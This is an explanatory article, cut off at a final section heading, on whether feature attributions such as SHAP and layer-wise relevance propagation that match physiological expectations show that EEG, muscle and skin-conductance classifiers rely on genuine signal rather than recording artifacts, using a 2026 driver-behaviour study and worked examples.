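# Do physiologically plausible feature attributions show that a classifier is not exploiting artifacts?

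## What are artifacts, physiological signals and feature attributions?

Physiological classifiers sort recordings of the body into categories. Some use electrodes on the scalp to estimate how hard a person is concentrating. Others distinguish imagined movements of the left and right hands, or use a driver's brain, muscle and skin signals to recognise whether the driver is braking or turning. Many are too complex for anyone to see directly how they reach an output, so researchers often compute feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They then compare these scores with what they would expect from physiology. If the two agree, many conclude that the classifier relies on the bodily process of interest and not on an artifact, such as a tensing muscle or a loose electrode that happens to correlate with the categories.

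### What a classifier learns

A classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers. Experimenters supply labeled segments of recordings, and a training procedure sets the numbers so that the formula's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

The labels often come from the design of the experiment. *Systematic Review of Experimental Paradigms and Deep Neural Networks* (KN and Gupta, 2023) surveyed 64 studies that used neural networks to detect mental workload from scalp recordings. About two thirds of the studies induced workload with tasks modelled on operating a machine, such as flight and driving simulators, and the rest used laboratory tasks. In the n-back, a common laboratory task, a person watches a series of numbers or shapes and responds when the current one matches the one shown n steps earlier. Raising n makes the task harder. If an experimenter labels the 1-back recordings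 "low workload" and the 3-back recordings "high workload", a classifier trained on these labels will exploit any difference between the two sets of recordings.

Suppose that people frown more during the 3-back. Frowning muscles produce fast electrical activity at the forehead, so a rule that maps this activity to "high workload" reduces the training error, just as a rule based on brain activity would. If the frown is easier to detect, the classifier will tend to learn the frown. The training procedure is still working correctly, because it only fits the labels and doesn't require the classifier to use brain activity. High test accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, because people will also frown in the test recordings. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Subject-Independent Motor Imagery Classification* (Bang and Lee, 2021) argues that, for deep networks in general, the model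 alone gives no way to tell whether its performance is based on neurophysiology or noise.

### Artifacts depend on the claim

EEG specialists normally use "artifact" to mean anything in a recording that the brain did not generate. The review *Research progress on the depth of anesthesia monitoring based on the electroencephalogram* divides artifacts into physiologic ones, which come from muscles, eyes, heart, sweat and movement, and extra-physiologic ones, which come from sources such as electrodes, mobile phones and pacemakers.

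A different definition works better for judging a classifier. An artifact is a regularity in the data that predicts the label but is not the process that the classifier's makers claim it measures. Genuine signal is the trace of that process in the recording. Each definition of "artifact" covers some cases that the other excludes. Blinks that are equally common in the easy and hard conditions contaminate a recording, but a classifier can't exploit them because they don't predict the label. Activity from the brain itself can also be an artifact in the second sense. If the hard version of a task has a more crowded screen, the visual cortex will respond to the crowding, and a classifier that detects this response is detecting the screen rather than the workload its makers claim it measures.

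Whether the same voltages count as signal or artifact also depends on the claim being made. Muscle activity in a driver's arms is signal for the claim "this person is turning the wheel", because contracting those muscles is part of turning the wheel. The same activity is an artifact for the claim "this person's brain intends to turn", though it may still predict the label extremely well. So we have to decide what the classifier is supposed to measure before we can list the artifacts in a dataset.

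### What the sensors record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp that arise when large numbers of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are active together. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of contracting muscle. Electrooculography (EOG) records eye movement, and it works because the eyeball resembles a small battery, positive at the cornea and negative at the retina. When the eye turns, the battery turns with it, and the voltage between electrodes on either side of the eyes shifts by some 5 to 20 microvolts (millionths of a volt) per degree. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes*, give these typical ranges:

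| Recording | Source | Size | Main frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | neurons in the cortex | 5–300 microvolts | 0.5–100 Hz |
| EMG (at the skin) | muscle fibres | 100–5,000 microvolts | 10–500 Hz |
| EOG | rotation of the eyeball | 50–3,500 microvolts | 0.1–40 Hz |

EEG is the weakest of the three, and eye and muscle voltages also reach the scalp electrodes.

A galvanic skin response (GSR) sensor measures skin conductance by applying a small constant voltage to the skin and recording how much current flows. The current depends on how active the sweat glands are. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion and stress, controls those glands. *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* distinguishes a baseline that drifts over minutes to hours from brief peaks that follow a stressful event within 1 to 5 seconds.

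Researchers usually treat an EEG trace as a sum of oscillations at different frequencies and measure the strength, or power, of the oscillations within a range of frequencies, called a band. Huang and colleagues put delta below 4 Hz, theta at 4 to 8 Hz, alpha at 8 to 13 Hz, beta at 13 to 30 Hz and gamma at 30 to 50 Hz. These limits are conventions and vary slightly between authors. A typical input feature for a classifier is a single number, such as theta power at one electrode over two seconds. In electrode names, F stands for frontal and P for parietal (towards the upper back of the head), while odd numbers mark the left side and even numbers the right.

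### What experts expect to see

The best-known expectation about workload is that frontal theta power rises and parietal alpha power falls as a task becomes more demanding (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025, *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*). Hans Berger, who made the first human EEG recording in 1924, had already found that mental effort blocks the alpha rhythm. In *An Evaluation of the EEG alpha-to-theta and theta-to-alpha band Ratios*, Raufi and Longo (2022) built workload measures on the theta and alpha pattern by dividing one band's power by the other's.

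The pattern is real but inexact. Pušica and colleagues note that band power separates the lowest workload from the highest but is not precise enough to distinguish the levels in between. In some people, theta can also rise with drowsiness, which is nearly the opposite of effort. Raufi and Longo cite work in which theta and alpha rise together, which is usually interpreted as fatigue.

One-sided movement produces left-right differences, or asymmetries, in brain and muscle signals. Each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite side of the body, so moving the left hand, or only imagining it, changes the rhythms over the right motor cortex more than those over the left. Muscle activity (EMG) differs between the sides when the limbs themselves do different work, as a driver's arms do when steering. *Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification* (Askari, Ensafdoust and colleagues,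 2026) therefore includes an index of EMG asymmetry among its features.

### Three ways to compute an attribution

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. One starts from the output expected when no feature is known, reveals the features one at a time, and notes how much the output changes at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on what came before it, a feature's SHAP value is its average step over all possible orders. For a feature $i$ in a set of features $F$:

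$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty set. $f(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

A workload classifier might use two features, frontal theta power (A) and parietal alpha power (B). For one recording, it might output 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only A known, 0.4 with only B and 0.9 with both.

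| Order | Step for A | Step for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

So A receives 0.4 and B receives 0.3, which add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. On their own, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.2. The other 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the averaging splits it evenly. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only this one meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

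The number of sets $S$ doubles with every added feature, so for most models software estimates the sum from a sample of them. Most models also can't run with missing inputs, so researchers commonly fill the gaps with values from other recordings, which treats the features as independent. To rank features for a whole dataset, researchers typically average the absolute SHAP values over many recordings.

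Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear case, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the network's gradient, and one backward pass computes them all. However, the gradient describes the network only near that image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets an attribution of zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes integrated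 gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient in this example is one half and the distance is 2, so the input gets an attribution of 1, equal to the full change in the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" that each layer of the network hands down to the layer before it, with none lost on the way. In their basic rule, a unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied:

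$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, $a_i$ is the activation of input unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection between them. A unit with relevance 0.8 whose two inputs supplied 3 and 1 hands down 0.6 and 0.2. Had they supplied 3 and −1, the shares would be 1.2 and −0.4, and the negative share marks evidence against the output. Bach and colleagues define LRP by the requirement that relevance is conserved, which several rules satisfy, so two correct implementations can produce different maps of the same decision.

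*Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (Sturm, Bach and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply LRP to EEG. In each trial, a person imagined moving their left or right hand, and LRP gave a relevance score to each of 58 electrodes at each of 301 time points. When the network classified a trial correctly and with high confidence, relevance was concentrated in small areas where a physiologist would look for signs of hand movement. When it classified a trial incorrectly or with low confidence, relevance also appeared at the front and back of the head, which Sturm and colleagues suspected was due to eye movements and visual activity.

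These methods can disagree even about a model simple enough to understand fully. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 0 and 0 at the baseline and 1 and 3 in the case being explained. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. The Shapley calculation credits half to each input, because the output stays at zero until both have increased. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

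### Plausible and faithful attributions

An attribution can look right to an expert and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness, terms they take from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For physiological signals, the people to convince are experts in physiology, so a plausible attribution is one that matches their expectations, such as the theta and alpha pattern.

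Jacovi and Goldberg's clearest example is a classifier with a second component that is trained on human-written explanations to produce a sentence justifying each output. These sentences may be very convincing. But the component has learned how people justify such decisions, and its sentences need not reflect how the classifier computed its output.

For the frowning participants, a faithful attribution would put high scores on fast activity at the forehead. An expert on workload would find that implausible, even though it would be the most useful thing the attribution could show. An attribution that highlighted frontal theta for the same classifier would be plausible but unfaithful. An expert can't tell from the map alone whether an attribution is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should therefore play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood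 the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An odd-looking map is also ambiguous, since either the model or the attribution method could be misbehaving. Sundararajan and colleagues found that they could not design an experiment that reliably separated the two, so they turned to mathematical conditions instead.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so every method will misdescribe the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful method will probably never be found. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. A method that has been faithful on photographs therefore needs to be tested again on EEG.

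## How does the argument run, and who makes it?

Researchers rarely set out the argument from plausible attributions step by step. They usually make it in a sentence or two of the discussion section, after the accuracy figures. In their 2026 study of driver behaviour, Askari and colleagues state it more plainly than most and describe enough of their method for a reader to check the basis for their conclusion.

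### The driving study

The recordings came from a public dataset described in *A multimodal physiological dataset for driving behaviour analysis* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2024). In a simulator on a moving platform, 35 people drove a simulated copy of an 11 km stretch of road near Beijing. Events along the route prompted them to brake when a pedestrian stepped out, change lanes when an obstacle blocked theirs, accelerate when a traffic jam cleared, or turn when a sign pointed left or right. Participants wore a cap with 59 EEG electrodes, two muscle sensors on the right leg and one on each arm, a skin conductance sensor on two fingers of the left hand, and eye-tracking glasses.

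Askari and colleagues, who report 30 participants, cut a two-second sample around each event marker, starting half a second before it. This gave them 17,882 samples, of which 35.9% were braking, 32.9% turning, 17.5% lane changes and 13.7% acceleration. Tao and colleagues count only 6,052 events, including a fifth category of uneventful driving. Askari and colleagues don't explain why they have nearly three times as many samples. If they took several samples from one event, near-copies may be in both the training and the test data.

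They computed the power in several frequency bands for every channel, along with three measures of how jagged the trace is, such as its line length (the total distance it travels up and down). They added two summary indices: the ratio of alpha to theta power, as a sign of cognitive load and drowsiness, and the EMG asymmetry index. That made 503 features. They then used the SHAP values of a preliminary model to pick the 250 most influential.

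The final classifier averages the outputs of two boosted-tree models. Each model sums the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The classifier correctly identified 80.91% of the 3,577 test samples, which were drawn at random from the same pool as the training data. Always answering "brake" would have scored about 36%. Braking was the easiest manoeuvre to recognise and acceleration the hardest.

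Askari and colleagues then added up the SHAP values by sensor type. EEG features received 75.2% of the total weight, EMG features 19.4% and GSR features 5.4%. The ranking of individual features was quite different, with GSR line length and the phasic (fast-changing) part of the GSR signal near the top, followed by low-frequency muscle power and EMG asymmetry. Among the EEG features, alpha and theta power were prominent.

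They matched each of these to a physiological account: alpha and theta to attention and workload, skin conductance to sudden arousal when a driver brakes, and asymmetry to uneven arm effort in a turn. They write that the findings "confirm that the model is not merely exploiting statistical artifacts" and that it has learned plausible representations of driver behaviour. The word "merely" allows that the model sometimes exploits artifacts, but they don't pursue that possibility. In the closing section, they say that the SHAP results enhance trust in the system's decisions.

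Askari and colleagues did take other precautions. Before computing features, they ran independent component analysis on the EEG. This method splits a recording into statistically independent parts, so that researchers can discard those that look like blinks, muscle activity or a bad electrode. They also retrained the classifier on each type of sensor alone and in pairs, and EEG alone reached 72.85%. However, they mention neither step in the passage where they rule out artifacts, and rely there entirely on the SHAP results.

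### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument needs something like this:

1. The attributions are faithful, so the features with high scores are the ones the model relies on.
2. Those features match what physiologists expect for these labels.
3. In this dataset, those features carry only the physiological process and no artifact.
4. A model that relied on an artifact would have produced a different pattern of attributions.

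Therefore, the model relies on genuine signal and not on an artifact.

Askari and colleagues argue at length only for the match with physiology. They take the rest more or less for granted.

If the attributions are faithful and the features carry only physiology, the model is using genuine signal when it relies on those features, and premise 4 isn't needed. Premise 4 is for readers who doubt that any feature carries only physiology. They can still count a plausible attribution as evidence, provided that models relying on artifacts seldom produce one.

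The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because they concern the features with high scores and the conclusion concerns the whole model. Askari and colleagues display the top 25 of their 250 features. A classifier that got most of its accuracy from physiology and the last ten percentage points from an artifact could produce the same top 25.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Faithfulness is a property of the attribution method, and researchers test it on models whose workings they know or have deliberately scrambled. The purity of the features depends on the recordings, particularly how much eye, muscle and electrode activity ends up in the EEG bands. The claim that an artifact would look different is the easiest to test directly, because experimenters can plant an artifact in the training data and examine the resulting attributions.

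The match with physiology rests on the existing literature, which is less consistent than most discussion sections suggest. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, had four men do a spatial memory task and an arithmetic task, each at two levels of difficulty, and rate their own workload on a standard questionnaire. For every task and EEG channel, they checked whether the people with more theta power also reported more workload. The relationship was statistically significant in only four combinations, three of them at the front of the head in the harder version of the memory task. In all four, ranking the men by theta power gave the same order as ranking them by reported workload.

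This is weaker evidence than it sounds, in either direction. Two unrelated rankings of four people agree perfectly one time in 24, and Yim and colleagues checked more than a hundred combinations, so chance alone could have produced a handful of perfect matches. The experiment is too small to cast much doubt on theta as a measure of workload, but it shows how easy it is to find some channel that behaves as textbooks predict.

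### What the feature set allowed SHAP to report

SHAP can attribute a prediction only to features the model receives. In the driving study, every feature came from a brain, muscle or skin sensor. Of the 503 features, only one, a GSR feature named "noise", has a name that suggests an artifact. There was no feature for eye movement, electrode contact quality or time since the session began.

Some of those measurements existed. The cap had electrodes for eye movement, which Askari and colleagues left out of the analysis, and Tao and colleagues had recorded each driver's gaze. Leaving out the eye electrodes makes some sense, because it stops the classifier from reading them directly. But if a glance towards the side of the road helped to identify turns, the classifier could still detect it from the eye voltages in the EEG, and SHAP would then attribute the prediction to something like "delta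 power at a frontal electrode". Other research groups often have no eye recordings. *A Multidimensional Benchmark of Public EEG Datasets for Driver State Monitoring* (2025) compares seven driving datasets, only some of which include eye-movement electrodes.

Some results would still have looked implausible. A specialist would have worried about high scores for gamma power over the jaw muscles, delta power just above the eyes, or GSR "noise". The check could therefore have exposed some artifacts, but it was weaker than it might seem, because Askari and colleagues name only the frequency bands, not the electrodes, when discussing the EEG features. The usual expectation about workload involves specific bands at specific electrodes.

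The way Tao and colleagues collected their data could have introduced artifacts that the feature names would not reveal. They recorded each type of event in a separate drive, except that turning shared its drive with uneventful driving. So every example labelled "brake" came from the braking drive. Over a 90-minute session, the gel under an electrode dries, the cap shifts and the driver gets tired or sweaty. Any of these could make one drive's recordings differ from another's, and a classifier could use the difference to identify the manoeuvre. The attributions would still show band power and skin conductance, because the classifier had no other features.

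The timing of the samples also fits poorly with the physiological accounts. The marker for a turn comes when the car enters a zone that begins about 100 m before the road sign. Participants were told to keep to at least 60 km/h, and at that speed a car covers 25 m in a second and a half. The typical "turn" sample therefore ends some 75 m before the sign. Drivers may already be shifting their grip by then, but they are probably not yet turning the wheel very far. If EMG asymmetry helps to identify these samples, it may reflect preparation for the turn or something else, such as how people held the wheel during that particular drive.

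Skin conductance (GSR) raises a similar problem. The skin takes 1 to 5 seconds to respond, so a sample that ends after 1.5 seconds catches the beginning of the response at best. Askari and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of GSR alone (40.59%) to this slowness, yet they interpret the high rank of GSR line length as sensitivity to sudden arousal. Line length adds up every small fluctuation in the trace, and the sensor sat on two fingers of a hand holding a steering wheel. A change of grip could therefore increase line length without any change in arousal.

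The paper's importance score also doesn't connect a feature to a particular manoeuvre, because it sums the SHAP values over all four. The score alone therefore can't show whether asymmetry mattered for turns or skin conductance for braking, the pairings one would expect from physiology.

### Why the summed weights favour EEG

The paper doesn't list its 503 features, but its description is detailed enough to reconstruct the count. Each channel has three time-domain measures. On top of these, each EEG channel has five frequency bands, each EMG channel three and the GSR channel two. If the alpha/theta ratio and EMG asymmetry are one number each, the total comes to exactly 503:

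| Sensor | Number of features | Share of features | Share of SHAP weight | Average weight per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | 59 × (3 + 5) + 1 = 473 | 94.0% | 75.2% | 0.16% |
| EMG | 4 × (3 + 3) + 1 = 25 | 5.0% | 19.4% | 0.78% |
| GSR | 1 × (3 + 2) = 5 | 1.0% | 5.4% | 1.08% |

If all features had mattered equally, EEG would have received 94% of the weight. It received 75.2%, so the average EEG feature counted for much less than the average muscle or skin feature. Askari and colleagues acknowledge that the EEG share partly reflects the number of channels. They also attribute it to the central role of cognition in driving, but the share alone can't support that explanation.

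The published shares may cover all 503 features or only the 250 in the final model, but the ordering is the same either way. Muscle and skin sensors supply at most 30 features, so at least 220 of the 250 must be EEG features. If the shares cover only those 250, the average EEG feature would carry at most 0.34% of the weight, less than half the EMG average.

Another reason the paper's SHAP totals favour large groups is that it takes the absolute value of each score before summing, so contributions that cancel out in the model's output still count in full. Suppose each of the 473 EEG features pushes the output up or down by 0.01, at random. Most of these pushes cancel, leaving a typical combined effect of about 0.01 × √473, or 0.22, but their absolute values add up to 4.73. A single GSR feature that moved the output by 0.22 would have as much effect as all the EEG features together but would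 receive only about 4% of the total weight.

This is an extreme case. The real EEG features can't all be noise, because EEG alone supported a fairly accurate classifier. But EEG's 75.2% share doesn't measure how much the classifier depends on brain activity, or show how much of the voltage at those 59 electrodes came from the brain.

### Earlier EEG research

Researchers have checked EEG classifiers against physiology for about as long as they have used deep networks on EEG. Some early work built physiology into the classifier's input. In *Learning Representations from EEG with Deep Recurrent-Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bashivan, Yeasin and colleagues (2015) classified mental load by turning each stretch of EEG into a small colour picture of the scalp. The three colour channels held theta, alpha and beta power, chosen because earlier research had linked these bands to memory. A network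 designed for video then classified sequences of these pictures with an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 15.3% for the best earlier result on this task.

The choice of inputs is well motivated, but it also limits any later explanation, because such a network can only rely on patterns of theta, alpha and beta power. The workload models in *Comparing ANOVA and PowerShap Feature Selection Methods via Shapley Additive Explanations* have an even narrower range of inputs, using only features of the ratios between frontal theta and parietal alpha power. Any feature that SHAP ranked highly therefore had to be a theta and alpha feature.

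Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding*, trained networks to distinguish left-hand movement, right-hand movement, foot movement and rest. They gave the networks nearly raw EEG, so they couldn't assume that the networks would use the expected frequency bands. Decades of research had given them "clear expectations" about which bands and scalp areas should matter, and they designed their maps to check that the networks were using actual brain signals. To make one kind of map, they changed the strength of a single frequency band at a single electrode and recorded how the network's output changed. The maps showed the alpha, beta and gamma patterns expected for movement, including the difference between the two sides of the head for hand movements.

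Schirrmeister and colleagues were more careful than many who came after them. They changed the network's input and watched its output, which tests what the network responds to, whereas a correlation between the two might have another cause. To check for the influence of eye movements, which produce most of their power at low frequencies, they also removed everything below 4 Hz and trained the networks again. The average accuracy of their deep network fell only from 84.0% to 83.1%. They acknowledged that their maps could only show how the networks used known band power features. The deep network made somewhat different mistakes from an older method built on band power, which suggested to them that it was also using something else, but the maps couldn't show what.

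A year later, the argument appeared in a widely used paper, *EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a compact network for brain-computer interfaces and tested it on four kinds of EEG task. According to the abstract, the network's interpretable features suggest that its performance was "not due to artifact or noise sources in the data". The introduction makes the stronger claim that the analysis will show this.

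One of the four datasets shows why the bolder version is hard to defend. Participants watched a rapid series of pictures and pressed a button whenever they saw a person or a vehicle. The network had to distinguish these targets from the other pictures using the second of EEG after each one. That second includes the P300, the brain's response to a rare target, but it may also include the button press and the brain and muscle activity that goes with it. Like the P300, the press predicts the label. A map that shows a P300 in the right place is therefore good evidence that the network detects the P300, but not that it ignores the press.

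### How strongly recent papers put it

In papers from 2025 and 2026, the argument ranges from the "confirm" of Askari and colleagues to open doubt.

In 2025, Colafiglio, Lombardi and colleagues, in *Explainable Evaluation of Emotion Recognition with Low-Cost EEG*, used a four-electrode headset to train classifiers to recognise four emotional states in 30 people watching music videos. The classifiers reached about 70% accuracy on people they hadn't been trained on. For excitement, the top SHAP features were theta and alpha power at the front of the head, which the paper calls "consistent with prior findings". These features were mainly on the left, which the paper counts as support for a theory linking emotion to frontal asymmetry. This is a weaker claim than saying that the classifier doesn't exploit artifacts. The paper also partly reverses the argument by using the attributions as evidence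 for the physiology.

The same paper gives a reason to be wary of that, because Colafiglio and colleagues found that different people's SHAP profiles for the same emotion had correlations clustered near zero. An average of such profiles may not describe anyone. Yet the paper gives each of the four averages its own physiological explanation, ranging from attention (for excitement) to preparation for action (for anger). The literature on EEG and emotion is large, and a researcher who looks for a precedent after seeing the results will usually find one. Such a match is much weaker evidence than one the researchers predicted, as Schirrmeister and colleagues did.

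Some papers argue from plausible timing instead of plausible features. In *Mind2Drive*, Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from four people driving a small electric car on public roads and predicted whether the car would go straight, turn left or turn right. Their best network averaged about 91% accuracy. Predictions were best 400 to 600 milliseconds ahead, which they say corresponds to a "critical neural preparatory phase" before the manoeuvre.

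Half a second is a reasonable time for the brain to prepare a movement, but also for a driver to look into the side road or start moving an arm. The paper labels each EEG window by what the car is doing a set time after the window ends, which doesn't by itself exclude windows from a turn that is already under way. Alosaimi and colleagues also found that minimal preprocessing gave better predictions than pipelines designed to remove artifacts. Those pipelines may have damaged useful brain activity or removed artifacts that the networks were using, and the timing of the peak can't show which.

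In *Driver-Intention Prediction with Deep Learning*, Alavi, Shah and colleagues (2026) are the most cautious of the group. Their participants watched a car drive along a simulated road and imagined steering it, without touching the wheel. A network distinguished left turns, right turns and straight driving with 83.7% accuracy. Maps of the average EEG for each condition showed strong activity at the front of the head, on the left for left turns and on the right for right turns. This activity could reflect the intention to steer, but Alavi and colleagues write that the maps probably also capture eye movements, because people looked in the direction of the turn.

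They had drawn those maps from EEG already cleaned with independent component analysis, the method Askari and colleagues also used. The network itself had received the uncleaned recordings, in which any trace of eye activity would have been at least as strong. Alavi and colleagues consider eye activity a fair contribution if the aim is to steer a vehicle. That is reasonable for a steering aid, but it means giving up the claim that the network decodes the driver's intention from the brain alone.

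## Do attributions report what the model uses?

The argument from plausible attributions assumes that the model relies on the features with high scores. Classifiers with one or two inputs are a good test of this assumption, because their formulas show what they use. If an attribution method misleads readers about such simple classifiers, they have little reason to trust it unchecked on a model with 250 inputs.

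### An artifact and its correlate

Suppose a workload classifier receives forehead muscle activity (A), which is an artifact, and frontal theta power (B). Its formula uses only A. In this dataset, people frown exactly when their theta power rises, so each feature can be inferred from the other. The classifier's average output is 0.5, and its output for one recording of a frowning person is 0.9.

SHAP values depend on the model's output "when only B is known", which can mean two things. The conditional version averages the output over recordings with the same value of B. Those recordings all contain the same frown, so the average is 0.9. The interventional version holds B fixed and fills in A from recordings of every kind, which gives 0.5.

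| | Conditional | Interventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with neither known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only A known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with only B known | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Output with both known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SHAP value of A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| SHAP value of B | 0.2 | 0 |

In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.4, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.2. An expert would see theta power mattering as much as muscle activity, even though replacing the theta values with random numbers would not change the classifier's output. The unused feature gets less credit when the correlation is weaker. If the output is A, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, then B receives ρ/2 times its own value.

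Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the approximation is the correct definition, because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can inflate the scores of highly correlated features. The conditional version, however, requires expectations that are hard to estimate (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on whether one wants to describe the model or the data.

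The interventional version is better suited to testing whether a classifier exploits an artifact, because that is a question about the model. The unnatural combinations even help, since a frown detector and a workload detector would give different answers for a recording that combines a frown with low theta power. But the model was not trained on such recordings, so its response to them may be arbitrary.

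The driving study used boosted trees. The usual tool for these is the tree explainer in the SHAP software package. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reports that this explainer runs the interventional version by default when the user supplies a reference dataset. Without one, it falls back to a mode called "tree path dependent", according to the SHAP documentation. Another package, shapiq, uses a path-dependent mode by default. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, path-dependent modes follow both branches and weight them by how many training samples went down each.

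Under either setting, a feature that no tree splits on gets an attribution of zero, as theta power would in this example. If the trees do split on theta, the path-dependent mode can assign it some of the credit for muscle activity, because the recordings that reach the high-theta branch are mostly those with frowns, and the sample counts further down reflect that. A paper that reports SHAP values for trees therefore needs to state which setting it used.

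Correlated features cause another problem that neither version solves. When two features, A and B, carry nearly the same information, the one a model relies on more may depend on training details such as the random seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Among equally accurate models, some rely more on A and others more on B. A faithful ranking has to differ between these models, a stable one has to be the same for all of them, and a complete one has to put either A or B first. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two attributions, before an empirical correction. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, one feature would get about five times the score of the other. Training the same classifier again could reverse the order, which a researcher who trains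 only once would not see.

### Features that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a different problem, in which the attribution is correct and readers still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose one channel records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance:

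$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier has weights 1 and −1. The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative channel. In another of their examples, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second only 0.04. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and its weight on the second channel is twice that on the first, with the same sign.

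*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) derives how popular attribution methods behave in a slightly more general version of this problem. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Standard LRP, which reduces to the weights for a linear model, does too.

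The size of the scores is easy to check in the example with weights 1 and −1. Let $s$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $n$ be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. For two recordings in which $s$ is 1, the SHAP values are:

| Recording | Interventional, $x_1$ | Interventional, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $n = 3$ | 4 | −3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
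| $n = −3$ | −2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Each pair of scores adds up to 1, the classifier's output. The conditional version does better on the first recording but attributes most of the output to the suppressor on the second. Over many recordings, the absolute interventional scores average about 1.8 for the informative channel and 1.6 for the suppressor.

All of these scores accurately reflect the formula, since the classifier uses $x_2$, though only to clean $x_1$. Readers are mistaken when they infer from a high score that the feature itself carries information about the label.

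A classifier that exploits an artifact can still have plausible attributions, because it may use a physiological feature to remove noise from the artifact. Suppose an electrode near the temple picks up both jaw tension and an alpha rhythm, but only jaw tension differs between the easy and hard tasks. A parietal electrode picks up only the alpha rhythm. The best classifier subtracts the parietal voltage from the temple voltage, which leaves only jaw tension. Parietal alpha, one of the best-known signs of workload, still gets a high attribution score. The scores are faithful and look plausible, but the classifier tells the tasks apart only by jaw tension.

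Conversely, a high score for an electrode beside the eyes may mean that the classifier is subtracting blinks from the other channels, which is sensible. The sign of the weight isn't enough to tell whether the classifier is subtracting blinks or exploiting them, as the example with two positive weights shows. Rankings based on absolute values also discard the sign.

### From weights to activation patterns

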